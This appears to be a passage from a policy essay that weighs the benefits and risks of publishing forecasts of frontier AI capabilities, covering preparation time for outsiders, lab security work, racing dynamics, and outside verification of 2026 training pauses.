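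A forecast that speeds up the labs slightly may still be worth publishing if it gives everyone else more time to prepare. For example, if a forecast led labs to reach a dangerous capability two weeks earlier, but also led governments and software companies to start preparing six months earlier, it would give them about five and a half more months to prepare. If nobody outside the labs acted on the forecast, there would be two weeks less to prepare.

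People outside the labs need public forecasts most. OpenAI can guess from its own work roughly what Anthropic will be able to build next year, but a hospital, a water company or a legislator can't. Outsiders therefore learn a lot from published estimates that the labs could mostly work out themselves. This is the strongest argument against keeping forecasts secret. It applies much more to estimates of capability than to launch dates, since a hospital gains little from knowing the exact day a model will come out.

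Warnings do lead to action when they are specific. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a serious security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Someone had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February without knowing it was dangerous, but the project released a new version only after OpenAI reported the flaw. A general forecast that AI will soon find many such flaws gives maintainers no particular error to fix, but it could persuade them to release fixes faster.

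Forecasts can also give labs time to prepare. Suppose protecting a model's weights takes 12 weeks. A lab that sees the need only six weeks before it wants to start training has to delay for six weeks or train without the protection. With 12 weeks' notice, it could finish the work in time. A good forecast of its own models' capabilities would help most, but evidence that rivals were approaching the same danger could help persuade its managers to start early.

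### Launch dates, capabilities and restraint

In 2026, launch dates were the least useful information for a lab deciding whether to slow down, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept launching models during or soon after their pauses. The prices of those models could still tempt a rival to launch its own sooner.

Capability estimates can either slow the race or speed it up. If an estimate shows that all the leading labs are approaching a dangerous level, each has a reason to want a common limit, such as the one Altman and Brockman propose. If it shows that a rival is three months behind the leader instead of nine, the leader can delay less without losing its lead. The same report may contain both findings, so its effect depends partly on which one executives and politicians notice. Estimates of what frontier models as a group can do should encourage racing less than a ranking of the labs, and are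 just as useful for preparation.

Verified reports of restraint would help most. No training pause in 2026 came with a published outside check that training had stopped, and news of one restart came three weeks late. Anthropic's delay is a chance to do better, because its embedded evaluators could report in January whether pretraining had begun, without revealing anything about the model.
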